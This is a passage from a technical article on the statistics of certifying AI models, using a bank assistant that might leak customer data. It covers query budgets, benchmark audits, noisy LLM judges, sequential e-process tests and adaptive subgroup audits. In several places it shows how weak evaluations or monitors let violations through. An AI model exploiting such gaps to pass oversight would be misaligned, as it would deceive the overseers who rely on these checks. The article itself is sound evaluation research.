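Srivastava applies the hidden-violation argument to estimating risk. In this version a hash function, a formula that scrambles each input into a number between 0 and 1, marks the input if the number is below ε. Srivastava picks the function at random from a family in which any m marks behave as if they were independent. The theorem (5.1 in the paper) then says that any adaptive evaluator with at most m queries has a worst-case expected error of at least

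(εL/4)(1 − mε),

where L is the difference in expected loss between marked and unmarked inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and 125 queries, the error is at least 0.0002, about a fifth of the risk that the evaluator is trying to measure.

This bound reaches zero at 1,000 queries only because the proof adds up the chances of a hit on each query. The sharper formula (1 − ε)ᵐ holds for adaptive queries as well as independent samples, provided the queries are all different. Srivastava says it does not carry over to adaptive queries, but an earlier lemma in the same paper shows that each new query hits with probability ε whatever came before, so the chances of a miss can be multiplied together.

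Real violations usually cluster. A tester who discovers that the assistant believes anyone claiming to be an executor will try more claims like that, and this adaptive search will probably find more disclosures than a random sample would. But if it finds no violations, the checker must assume something about where violations occur in order to claim a lower violation rate than random sampling would support.

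### Accepting a nearly compliant assistant

The all-clean test often fails good assistants. An assistant with a violation rate of 0.5 in 1,000, half the bank's limit, would fail a run of 2,995 queries 78% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would still fail 26% of the time. If the bank is content with such assistants, it needs a tolerant tester, which must accept nearly compliant models as well as perfect ones.

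Goldreich (2016), in *Ramifications and related topics*, defines a tolerant tester as one that accepts objects within a smaller distance of the property and rejects those beyond a larger distance, each with high probability. A tester can tolerate a few faults without extra queries. If it makes q queries, each uniformly distributed, it will encounter a fault at most 10% of the time in an object with faults in only 1/(10q) of its positions. For the bank's 2,995 queries, that covers violation rates up to about 1 in 30,000. Greater tolerance usually takes more queries, because the checker has to estimate how far the model is from compliance. Raskhodnikova treats tolerant testing and estimating this distance as equivalent tasks.

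For a pointwise rule, the checker can use a method from factory inspection, in which an inspector draws n items and accepts the batch if no more than c are defective. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives two equations that fix n and c. The probability of seeing c or fewer defects should be 1 − α at the defect rate the inspector wants to accept and β at the rate the inspector wants to reject, where α is the allowed chance of wrongly rejecting a batch and β the allowed chance of wrongly accepting one. Since n and c are whole numbers, the checker looks for the smallest n for which some c keeps the chances of these errors at or below α and β.

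If the bank wants to accept 0.5 violations in 1,000 and reject 1 in 1,000, with both errors at 5%, the smallest plan is 31,411 queries with up to 22 violations allowed. With only 21 allowed, no sample size works: by the time the run is long enough to catch the bad assistant, it fails the acceptable one too often. The count depends heavily on how close the two rates are:

| Rate to accept (rejecting 1 in 1,000) | Violations allowed | Queries |
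|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,995 |
| 0.1 in 1,000 | 2 | 6,294 |
| 0.5 in 1,000 | 22 | 31,411 |
| 0.9 in 1,000 | about 970 | about 1,030,000 |

The expected numbers of violations at the two rates differ by n times the gap between the rates. Each count also varies by chance, by roughly the square root of its expected value, or √(np), where p is the violation rate. The checker can tell the rates apart once the difference is a few times larger than this variation, so n must be a multiple of p divided by the square of the gap. When the lower rate is zero, the gap is ε and n grows as 1/ε. When ε stays fixed and the lower rate moves towards it, n grows as the inverse square of the gap. If both rates shrink in proportion, n again grows only as 1/ε, and separating 0.5 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes about 314,000 queries. The majority tester described earlier needs on the order of 1/ε² samples because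 it has to detect a small gap between rates near one half, where p is large.

In all these cases, the number of queries needed depends on the Hellinger divergence between the two violation rates. For small rates, this is about half the squared difference between their square roots. Pensia and colleagues explain that when both errors have the same limit δ, the number of samples needed is within a constant factor of ln(1/δ) divided by the divergence. The divergence is 0.0005 for the strict check, which distinguishes rates of 0 and 0.001, and 0.000043 for the tolerant check, which distinguishes 0.0005 and 0.001. The tolerant check should therefore need about 11.7 times as many queries as the strict one, close to the exact figure of 10.5.

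The number of extra queries needed for tolerance is predictable for a pointwise rule, because the distance from compliance is the violation rate. Relational rules can require many more. In *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, Fischer and Fortnow construct a property that an ordinary tester can check with a number of queries that depends only on ε, while every tolerant tester needs a number that grows as a power of the object's size.

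The object contains many copies of a string, together with a short proof that the string consists of two palindromes placed end to end. Testing this directly takes on the order of the square root of the string's length in queries, but the proof lets an ordinary tester confirm it with a few spot checks. However, the proof takes up so little of the object that an object with a perfect string and a completely garbled proof is still nearly compliant. A tolerant tester has to accept such an object, so it cannot rely on the proof and has to test the string directly.

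### Testing many rules at once

The bank will have more than one rule. It might also forbid the assistant from giving tax advice, insulting customers or promising a loan. It can score the same conversations against every rule. Suppose there are 100 rules, each with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 conversations. The number of queries the bank needs depends on what it wants to claim after the check.

If the assistant is released only when no conversation breaks any rule, 2,995 queries are still enough. An assistant that exceeds the tolerance on even one rule has less than a 5% chance of passing, and any other faults can only lower that chance. The drawback is that an acceptable assistant is more likely to fail, because a single violation of any of the 100 rules is enough to block its release.

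More often, the bank will want a separate verdict on each rule, so that it can fix the failures and sign off the rest. Each rule whose violation rate exceeds its tolerance could then pass by luck. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, the bank can allow each rule a 0.05/100, or 0.0005, probability of passing wrongly. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works even if violations of different rules tend to occur together. The bank then needs ln(2,000)/0.001, or about 7,600 conversations (7,598 exactly), compared with 299,500 for 100 separate tests. With 10,000 rules it would need 12,200. The assistant runs only once per conversation, but the bank must score each conversation against every rule.

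Sharing queries works only if one test distribution suits all the rules. For example, if most people who ask about loans have already logged in, the bank could not test loan promises on the 149 conversations it drew from unverified callers. Even with shared queries, tolerating a violation rate of 0.5 in 1,000 on each of 100 rules takes roughly 125,000 queries, with both errors divided in the same way.

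The same correction applies when a checker tests one rule under many conditions. GS and colleagues tested a policy for driving a simulated car in 10,000 episodes under each of 12 combinations of sensor noise and changes to the car's dynamics, with a failure limit of 5%. With no disturbance, the policy failed 459 episodes (4.59%), but the corrected upper bound on its failure rate was 5.12%, so it was not certified. Under one of the altered dynamics settings, it failed 431 episodes and was certified because the bound was 4.82%.

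## What the query counts mean for evaluation budgets

The bank needs 2,995 clean conversations to support its claim at 95% confidence. Scoring them costs about $150 if a language model judges them at 5 cents each, and about $15,000 if a person reads them at $5 each. Both prices are illustrative, and neither includes running the assistant or producing the customer's side of the conversation.

| Tolerance | Clean queries needed (95% confidence) | Machine judging, 5 cents each | Human review, $5 each |
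|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $15 | $1,495 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $150 | $14,975 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $1,498 | $149,780 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $14,979 | $1,497,860 |

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each response, at a cost of $5, testing for a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 takes about 25,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises any of these costs by only 54%. The 31,411-query plan, which an assistant with half the permitted violation rate usually passes, costs $1,571 with automated review and $157,055 with human review.

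### What existing test suites can support

Kaur applied the same arithmetic to eight widely used safety test suites without running any model. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed violation rates, based on published estimates, of 8% for frequent harms, 2.5% and 0.3% for less frequent ones, and 1% for frontier models.

Kaur calculated how often a bad model would get through each suite without a violation. The audit also covered power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, here between one model and another with half its violation rate. For this, Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of test runs per setting and applied a standard significance test at the 5% level. Four of the suites show the range:

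| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 77.9% | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67.0% | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 12.2% | 59.3% |

A model that breaks the rule once in 1,000 prompts would therefore get a perfect score on AdvBench more often than not. For comparing two models, none of the eight suites reached 80% power, a customary target, at the 1% rate, which would take 3,679 prompts per model. Half of the suites reached it at 8%. Showing that a single model's rate is below 1% takes only 299 prompts without a violation, and seven of the eight suites have that many prompts.

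Kaur then calculated how many clean prompts different claims require. In this table, a bad model violates the rule at the rate shown at the top of the column, and an acceptable model violates it half as often.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result halves the odds that the model is bad | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A bad model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
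| The result divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The result divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A run of any length with no violations also gives an upper bound on the violation rate, which is 0.57% for AdvBench and 0.14% for SafetyBench. SafetyBench has enough prompts to support every claim in the 1-in-100 column. AdvBench has too few to divide the odds by 100, so Kaur's conclusion that existing suites can support every claim in that column does not hold for it. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, no claim in the 1-in-100,000 column is feasible, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

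Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections. For requests like those, this result barely rules out a violation rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. A model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce the same result 74% of the time.

Kaur acknowledges most of the audit's limits. The exact power figures are uncertain because the assumed rates are, but this matters little given how much feasibility differs between rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The suites also measure different things, which is a bigger problem. XSTest contains safe requests and measures whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The lowest and highest power figures therefore both come from suites that aren't designed to elicit harmful behaviour.

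A longer suite also doesn't help if its prompts are unlike those the model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but about 0.06 against the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so attackers' messages could be closer to the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

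### How much evidence a clean result provides

A clean run of n queries multiplies the odds that a model is bad by

Λ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ,

where p₁ is the bad model's violation rate and p₀ the acceptable model's. This is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a rate of 1 in 1,000 or half that. After 520 clean prompts, Λ is 0.77, and the probability that the model is bad has fallen only from 50% to 44%. A single violation would instead have raised it to 61%.

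At higher violation rates, a run with one violation can be evidence that a model is acceptable. If a bad model violates on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, we should expect about five violations in 520 prompts from the bad model and between two and three from the acceptable one. Seeing just one violation divides the odds that the model is bad by 6.8, and seeing none divides them by 13.7. Kaur finds that when the acceptable rate is half the bad one, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single violation if the bad rate is above about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts.

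The bank's run of 2,995 queries is long enough for this to happen. A bad assistant should produce three violations, so a run with only one violation lowers the odds that the assistant is bad by a factor of 2.2. The all-clean test still rejects the assistant, because the bank set the pass mark at zero violations before the run started.

The evidence the bank should require depends on both the stakes and the odds, before the test, that the assistant is bad. If those odds are O, and releasing a bad assistant would cost L times as much as a needless delay, the evidence has to reduce the odds by a factor of at least L × O. With less evidence than that, releasing the assistant has a higher expected cost than delaying it.

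Suppose releasing a bad assistant costs the bank 100 times as much as a needless delay. If the bank starts with a 10% probability that the assistant is bad, it needs enough evidence to divide the odds by 11, which takes 4,813 clean queries. Starting at 50% takes 9,204 queries, and starting at 90% takes 13,595. Machine judging costs $241, $460 and $680 respectively. If the bank starts with odds of 1 to 100 or lower that the assistant is bad, the formula requires no test at all, so someone other than the assistant's developers should probably choose the starting odds.

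### Similar prompts and repeated replies

Similar prompts make all these budgets larger. Suppose the bank writes 300 pretexts and rewords each one ten times, and that results from the same pretext have a correlation of ρ. If each result has variance v, the sum of m independent results has variance mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the total becomes

mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

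The factor in brackets is the design effect, which also appears in Kaur's correction for prompt families. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ρ is the share of total variance that lies between groups, and that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect. With ten prompts per pretext and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The bank's 3,000 prompts then give about as precise an estimate as 1,580 independent ones, and its intervals are 38% wider.

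By this estimate, the bank needs 5,691 prompts to match 2,995 independent ones, which raises the cost of human review to $28,455. Kaur recommends a more exact method, a beta-binomial model, in which each pretext has its own violation probability drawn from a beta distribution. Under this model, with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, a bad assistant has a 12% chance of a clean run on the 3,000 prompts. The chance would be 5% if the prompts were independent, and it is 21% by the design-effect shortcut. Getting the chance below 5% under the beta-binomial model takes 429 pretexts, or 4,290 prompts.

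In practice, ρ can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between answers to questions on the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. A model that scored 75% had a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if every question were treated as independent.

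Rewordings of a single pretext give the bank no more information than 1/ρ independent prompts would, however many it tests. That limit is ten prompts at ρ = 0.1 and just over one at ρ = 0.9. The bank should therefore estimate ρ from a pilot before paying for thousands of rewordings. It can do this with the statistical models that NIST recommends for benchmarks, which separate variation between items from variation within them.

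Sampling several replies to one prompt creates the same problem. In Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude 2, if a prompt was flagged when at least one of its five replies was harmful, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful replies out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic also noted that one of the four prompts caused trouble in about half of its sampled replies, which Kaur calls a verbal description of correlation. Repeated sampling is still common. Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests ten times each on Claude Haiku 5.5, which refused 84.3% of the time. Those 610 runs are equivalent to between 61 and 610 independent ones, or about 180 if the correlation is the same as in *Who Gets Named*.

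For a fixed number of replies, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that taking one reply from each of as many prompts as possible gives the lowest variance. This assumes that new prompts are free. If a new pretext costs C and each query costs c, the variance for a given budget is lowest with about

m = √( (C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

queries per pretext. Suppose a pretext costs $2 to write and ρ is 0.1. With machine judging at 5 cents, the bank should use each pretext about 19 times. With human review at $5, it should use each one only about twice.

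### Judges that make mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of compliant conversations it does not flag. If the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 80%, the number of conversations needed rises from 2,995 to 3,744, which adds only $37 to the cost of machine judging.

A judge with a specificity of 99% wrongly flags about 30 of 2,995 compliant conversations, or 37 of 3,744. If the bank counted every flag as a violation, even a perfect assistant would have less than one chance in 10 trillion of passing. The bank can avoid this by having a person read the flagged conversations, which costs about $187 for 37, and rejecting the assistant only for disclosures that the person confirms.

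The bank could try to avoid human review by correcting for the judge's known error rates. With sensitivity s, specificity c and a true violation rate p, the expected share of flagged conversations is

f = s × p + (1 − c)(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The correction works poorly when violations are much rarer than false alarms. If the judge flags 45 of 3,744 conversations, the estimated violation rate is 0.26%. If it flags 37, a difference that could easily be chance, the estimate is slightly below zero.

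Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerance. Their method converts the tolerance on violations into a limit on flags. For the bank, 0.1% becomes

t = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)ε = 1.079%.

Because people have to estimate the judge's error rates from labelled examples, Feng and colleagues lower the limit further. At 95% confidence, the model passes only if its share of flags is below

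t − 1.645 × √( t(1 − t)/n + ε²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − ε)²c(1 − c)/m₀ ),

where n is the number of conversations that the judge scores, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of violations and compliant conversations that people have labelled. With 1,000 labelled compliant conversations, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate alone lowers the bank's limit to about 0.56%. Even a perfect assistant would receive flags on 1% of its conversations, so it would almost never pass, however many conversations the judge scored. If the bank somehow knew the error rates exactly, it would still need about 178,000 conversations, at a cost of $8,900, to pass a perfect assistant 95% of the time.

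The method is better suited to common failures. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, and find that a good enough judge makes the test more powerful than one using the human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when a corrected machine estimate has less variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels. Their formula implies that at a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, the judge would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time on both violations and compliant conversations. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough for that benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for another one.

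Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the bank, ten ratings would raise the price of machine judging from 5 to 50 cents a conversation, but the judge would usually miss the same disclosures each time.

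The bank also has to measure the judge's sensitivity, which is hard because real disclosures are rare. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, people would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find 100. Staff could instead edit disclosures into otherwise compliant transcripts, which takes less work. Lee and colleagues show that the share of violations in the labelled set can differ from the share in real traffic, as long as the judge is equally likely to flag a violation in either. If staff write blunter disclosures than the assistant would, the judge may flag them more often than real ones, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

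### Guarantees for the judge itself

PAC-Bayes theorems bound a model's error on new examples using its error on the training examples and a penalty for the complexity of what it learned. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied these theorems to guardrail models, language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They froze each guardrail model and trained a small add-on to adapt it to a new dataset. They then compressed the add-on and measured its complexity as the number of bits needed to store it.

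The penalty depends on the number of bits divided by the number of training examples. Standard add-ons took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and the theorem guaranteed only that their error was at most 100%. The researchers got useful guarantees by making the add-ons tiny. In one version for a model with 8 billion parameters, the add-on's weights and their scale took 80 bits.

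With 792 training examples, the best upper bounds on five judges' error rates ranged from 36.0% to 39.5%, at 95% confidence. With about 300,000 examples, the bounds fell to between 16.9% and 22.6%, close to the error rates of 16.2% to 21.3% measured on test data from the larger dataset.

These limits apply to overall error, which is a poor measure of how many rare violations a judge catches. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a disclosure, a judge that never flags anything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. Even if half of the examples contained disclosures, a judge with an overall error rate of 16.9% could miss 33.8% of the disclosures.

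For a bank that buys a ready-made judge, a test on labelled examples the judge has never seen is simpler and more informative than the PAC-Bayes method. If the judge catches 160 of 200 planted disclosures, the bank can be 97.5% confident that its sensitivity on such disclosures is at least 73.8%. The PAC-Bayes method is more useful to someone who is training a judge and has too few labelled examples to set any aside. Its guarantee assumes that the monitored model, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same. Lamb and colleagues say that changing any of these requires a new calculation, which takes one pass over newly labelled examples if the judge has not changed.

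### The bank's complete budget

The bank can now price four versions of its check. It can sample conversations from all traffic or only from unverified callers, who take part in 1 conversation in 20. Either way, people can read every sampled conversation, or software can screen them and people can read the ones it flags. If each query starts from a different logged conversation, the bank also avoids the extra cost of similar prompts.

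Using the machine judge adds a fixed cost of $1,010 for preparing and scoring 200 planted disclosures. To keep the overall failure probability at 5%, the bank can allow 2.5% for overestimating the judge's sensitivity and 2.5% for a bad assistant passing by luck. If the judge catches 160 of the 200, the lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.738, and the bank needs ln(40)/(0.738 × 0.001), or about 5,000 conversations from all traffic. Scoring them costs $250, and reading about 50 false alarms costs another $250.

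| Plan | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, people read everything | $14,975 | $149,780 | $1,497,860 |
| All traffic, machine judge, people read flags | $1,510 | $6,010 | $51,010 |
| Unverified callers, people read everything | $745 | $7,485 | $74,890 |
| Unverified callers, machine judge, people read flags | $1,035 | $1,260 | $3,510 |

At the bank's tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the cheapest plan is to have people read 149 conversations with unverified callers, without a machine judge, because measuring the judge's accuracy would cost more. At somewhat stricter tolerances, using the judge costs less than relying on people alone. If the human readers overlook 1 disclosure in 10, they need to read 165 conversations instead.

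The $745 check is cheap partly because it often fails assistants that comply. An assistant with half the permitted violation rate would fail 78% of the time, and the bank would then have to pay for investigations and delays. To pass such an assistant 95% of the time, people would have to read about 1,570 conversations with unverified callers and allow up to 22 violations, at a cost of about $7,850. If the supplier updates the assistant every month, repeating this larger check after each update would cost about $94,000 a year.

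## Choosing tests as results arrive and stopping early

In the bank's larger check, people read about 1,570 conversations with unverified callers, and the assistant passes if they find at most 22 disclosures. If they have found only three after 800, the result looks settled, and stopping there would save the $3,850 it costs to read the other 770. A tester might also want to use the early results to decide what to ask next. The calculations so far don't cover stopping early or choosing queries this way, because they assume that the bank fixes the number of queries and the test distribution in advance.

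Stopping early is harmless when the verdict can no longer change. The bank can stop reading and fail the assistant at the 23rd disclosure. In the check that requires 149 clean conversations, the first disclosure fails the assistant, so if it discloses data to 2% of unverified callers, readers will read about 48 conversations on average. Problems arise when the verdict could still change and the bank decides whether to stop based on how the results look so far.

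### Why peeking breaks a fixed-size test

A bank that extends a failed run of 2,995 queries to 4,742 gives a bad assistant a second chance to pass. If the assistant's violation rate equals the tolerance, its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The chance reaches 10.8% if the bank would also extend the run to 6,294 queries and then to 7,752, allowing one more violation each time. If the bank kept extending the run indefinitely, the assistant would eventually pass. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that the error rate of repeated testing can reach 100% when the sample can grow without limit.

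*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) measures how much stopping early raises the false positive rate in 20,000 simulated trials of a reading app that does nothing. An analyst who tested once, with 1,000 pupils in each group, wrongly found an effect in 5.1% of trials. An analyst who tested after every 10 pupils per group, and stopped at the first significant result, did so in 37.6% of trials.

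### A test that allows stopping at any time

One remedy is to treat the test as a series of bets. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a contract between a Forecaster, who makes a claim (the null hypothesis), and a Skeptic, who doubts it. The Skeptic pays one dollar and receives an amount that depends on what happens. The Forecaster accepts the contract only if the expected payout is at most one dollar when the claim is true, so a large payout is evidence against the claim.

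For the bank, the null hypothesis is that the assistant discloses data to at least 2% of unverified callers, which corresponds to 1 violation in 1,000 conversations overall. The Skeptic thinks the rate is 1%. After each conversation, the Skeptic's wealth is multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at a rate of 1% divided by its probability at 2%. A clean conversation multiplies it by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102, and a disclosure by 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

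0.98 × (0.99/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.5 = 1,

so the Skeptic cannot expect to gain. At higher rates the Skeptic loses on average.

A bolder Skeptic could bet that the assistant never discloses anything. Each conversation without a disclosure then multiplies the stake by 1/0.98, but a single disclosure reduces it to zero.

| Result | Wealth, betting on 1% | Wealth, betting on 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.000 | $1.000 |
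| Clean | $1.010 | $1.020 |
| Clean | $1.021 | $1.041 |
| Disclosure | $0.510 | $0 |
| Clean | $0.515 | $0 |
| 360 more clean conversations | $19.93 | $0 |
| Clean | $20.13 | $0 |

A running total like this is an e-process: if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the bettor stops. If the Skeptic plans to stop on reaching $20, the average final wealth cannot exceed $1, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ by δ, however often anyone looks. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reports that Jean Ville, who published the inequality in 1939, called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin: a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's whole capital.

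The bank can therefore pass the assistant as soon as the wealth reaches $20, with the same 5% failure probability as before. The bet on 0% reaches $20 after 149 clean conversations, so the all-clean test is itself an e-process. The bet on 1% takes 296 clean conversations, but it can still reach $20 after disclosures, with about 68 more clean conversations for each one.

If the bank also fails the assistant when the wealth drops to 5 cents, it will fail an assistant with a rate of 1% at most 5% of the time, by the same argument with the two rates swapped. This procedure is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. It takes about 890 conversations on average for an assistant at 1% and 750 for one at 2%, compared with 1,570 under the fixed plan. At $5 per conversation, the average cost falls from $7,850 to about $4,450 at 1% and $3,750 at 2%. An assistant with a rate near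 1.4% takes longest, about 1,400 conversations on average, and some runs go well past 1,570, so the bank needs money in reserve.

Early stopping makes a real effect harder to detect when the tester does not know what size of effect to bet on. In the simulations in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, e-processes wrongly found an effect of the useless app in only about 2% of trials. When the app had a modest real effect, one e-process had detected it in 21% of trials by the time each group had 200 pupils, compared with 52% for a test planned for exactly that many pupils.

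E-processes also let one party continue another's work. Ramdas and Wang explain that the results of successive tests can be multiplied, even if the first result prompted the second test. If the supplier's test of the same claim ended with a wealth of $4, the bank only has to multiply that by five. The guarantee holds only if the supplier reports every test it ran, rather than running twenty and forwarding the best one.

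### Searching for a weak subgroup

The bank's claim is about an average, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of unverified callers claim to be the executor of a dead customer's will, and the assistant discloses data to 10% of them and to no other unverified callers. Its violation rate among unverified callers is 0.5%, a quarter of the limit, so it would usually pass. A tester who suspected the executor pretext would want to test it directly, but could then conclude little about the average.

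Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such a tester can conclude. They replace the claim about an average with two competing null hypotheses:

- The model's null hypothesis is that no sizeable subgroup of inputs performs below a threshold. "Sizeable" means above a chosen share of all inputs, which was 5% in the experiments.
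- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find such a subgroup within a set number of observations, called the budget, and will keep choosing failing subgroups from then on.

Rejecting the first means that the system has a weak subgroup. Rejecting the second means that it has passed this particular audit.

At each step the auditor uses the results so far to pick a subgroup, draws an input from it at random, and bets that the system's accuracy there is below the threshold. If the threshold is 85% correct answers, for example, the auditor might bet that the true figure is 65%. A wrong answer then multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and a right one by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row would turn $1 into almost $30, which is enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that every sizeable subgroup meets the threshold. If that hypothesis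 is true, no way of choosing subgroups makes the bets profitable on average.

The random draw within each subgroup matters because an auditor who writes the test cases, or has a language model write them, tests the system on the cases that this process tends to produce. Zhou and colleagues point out that a weakness found this way may affect a smaller share of real inputs than the chosen minimum.

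Testing the auditor's null hypothesis is harder because it concerns the future. Before the budget runs out, an auditor who is about to find a weak subgroup can have the same results as one who never will. Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability of a valid test declaring a deserved pass before that point is therefore at most the test's permitted error rate. Once the budget is spent, the betting starts in the other direction, and right answers increase the wealth.

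A pass means only that, at some point after the budget was used up, the auditor was still choosing a subgroup that met the threshold. This could be because the system has no weak subgroup or because the auditor is bad at finding one. Ruling out the second explanation requires a consistent strategy, meaning one that eventually settles on subgroups below the threshold whenever a weak subgroup exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that with a consistent strategy the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, so in that limit a pass certifies the system. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where errors occur can meet this condition, but a person following hunches may not. Even a consistent strategy can miss a weak subgroup within a budget of 40.

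### What the audits found

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated whether a system correctly answered each of the 448 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark. Accuracy in biology and physics always met the 85% threshold, while accuracy in chemistry depended on the scenario: 25% to 40% for a large fault, 50% to 75% for a medium one, 60% to 77% for a small one and 92% to 96% for none. They ran 100 audits per scenario, each with up to 250 observations.

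Their adaptive auditor had no subject labels for the questions. It converted each question's text into a list of numbers and retrained a small group of neural networks after every answer to predict where the system would fail. If the networks predicted a large enough subgroup of questions on which the system was weak, the auditor sampled from that subgroup. Otherwise it explored. The most successful betting method updated its estimate of the failure rate after each answer, and spread its stake over different starting times in case the auditor needed a while to find the fault.

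This auditor detected faults far more often than auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance. An "oracle" auditor, which knew where the fault was, needed only 15 to 25 observations. The fixed-plan auditors often passed faulty systems. These passes were mathematically correct, because the auditors' strategies had failed to find the fault, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the system was sound. When there was no fault, better auditors took longer to declare a pass because they kept finding the system's relatively weak areas. Changing the budget from 40 to 10 or 70 had little effect on how the methods compared.

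The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from hospital notes. People had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement by category ranged from 58% to 100%, and eleven categories fell below the threshold of 83%. The adaptive auditor was given only the text of the notes and the category definitions, but it learned to choose weak categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. Only an auditor given the list of weak categories in advance needed fewer observations.

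Some of these audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations, but the faults were large and the thresholds low. In the bank's case, an auditor who suspects a fault involving executors could bet on a disclosure rate of 10% against a limit of 2%. If that guess is right, proving the fault will take just over 40 conversations on average. A pass takes no fewer tests than before. Even with the boldest bet, it takes 19 right answers in a row after the budget is spent when the threshold is 85%, and 149 clean conversations when it is 98%.

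### Watching many streams at once

After release, the bank might monitor the assistant separately in each language or region and want an alarm if it goes wrong in any of them. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) study this problem for streams of results that should average zero, such as the differences between a model's predictions and the true outcomes. They keep a separate betting wealth for each stream and compare ways of combining these wealths.

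The standard method is a Bonferroni correction. With ten streams and a 5% false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm when any single wealth reaches $200 instead of $20. Another method averages the ten wealths, and a third multiplies them together, each with an alarm at $20. Bharti and colleagues also propose a balanced method, which takes half of the average plus half of the product. Two made-up cases show how they differ:

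| Method | Alarm at | One stream at $400, nine at $0.50 | All ten at $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest wealth (Bonferroni) | $200 | $400: alarm | $1.50: no alarm |
| Average | $20 | $40.45: alarm | $1.50: no alarm |
| Product | $20 | $0.78: no alarm | $57.67: alarm |
| Balanced | $20 | $20.62: alarm | $29.58: alarm |

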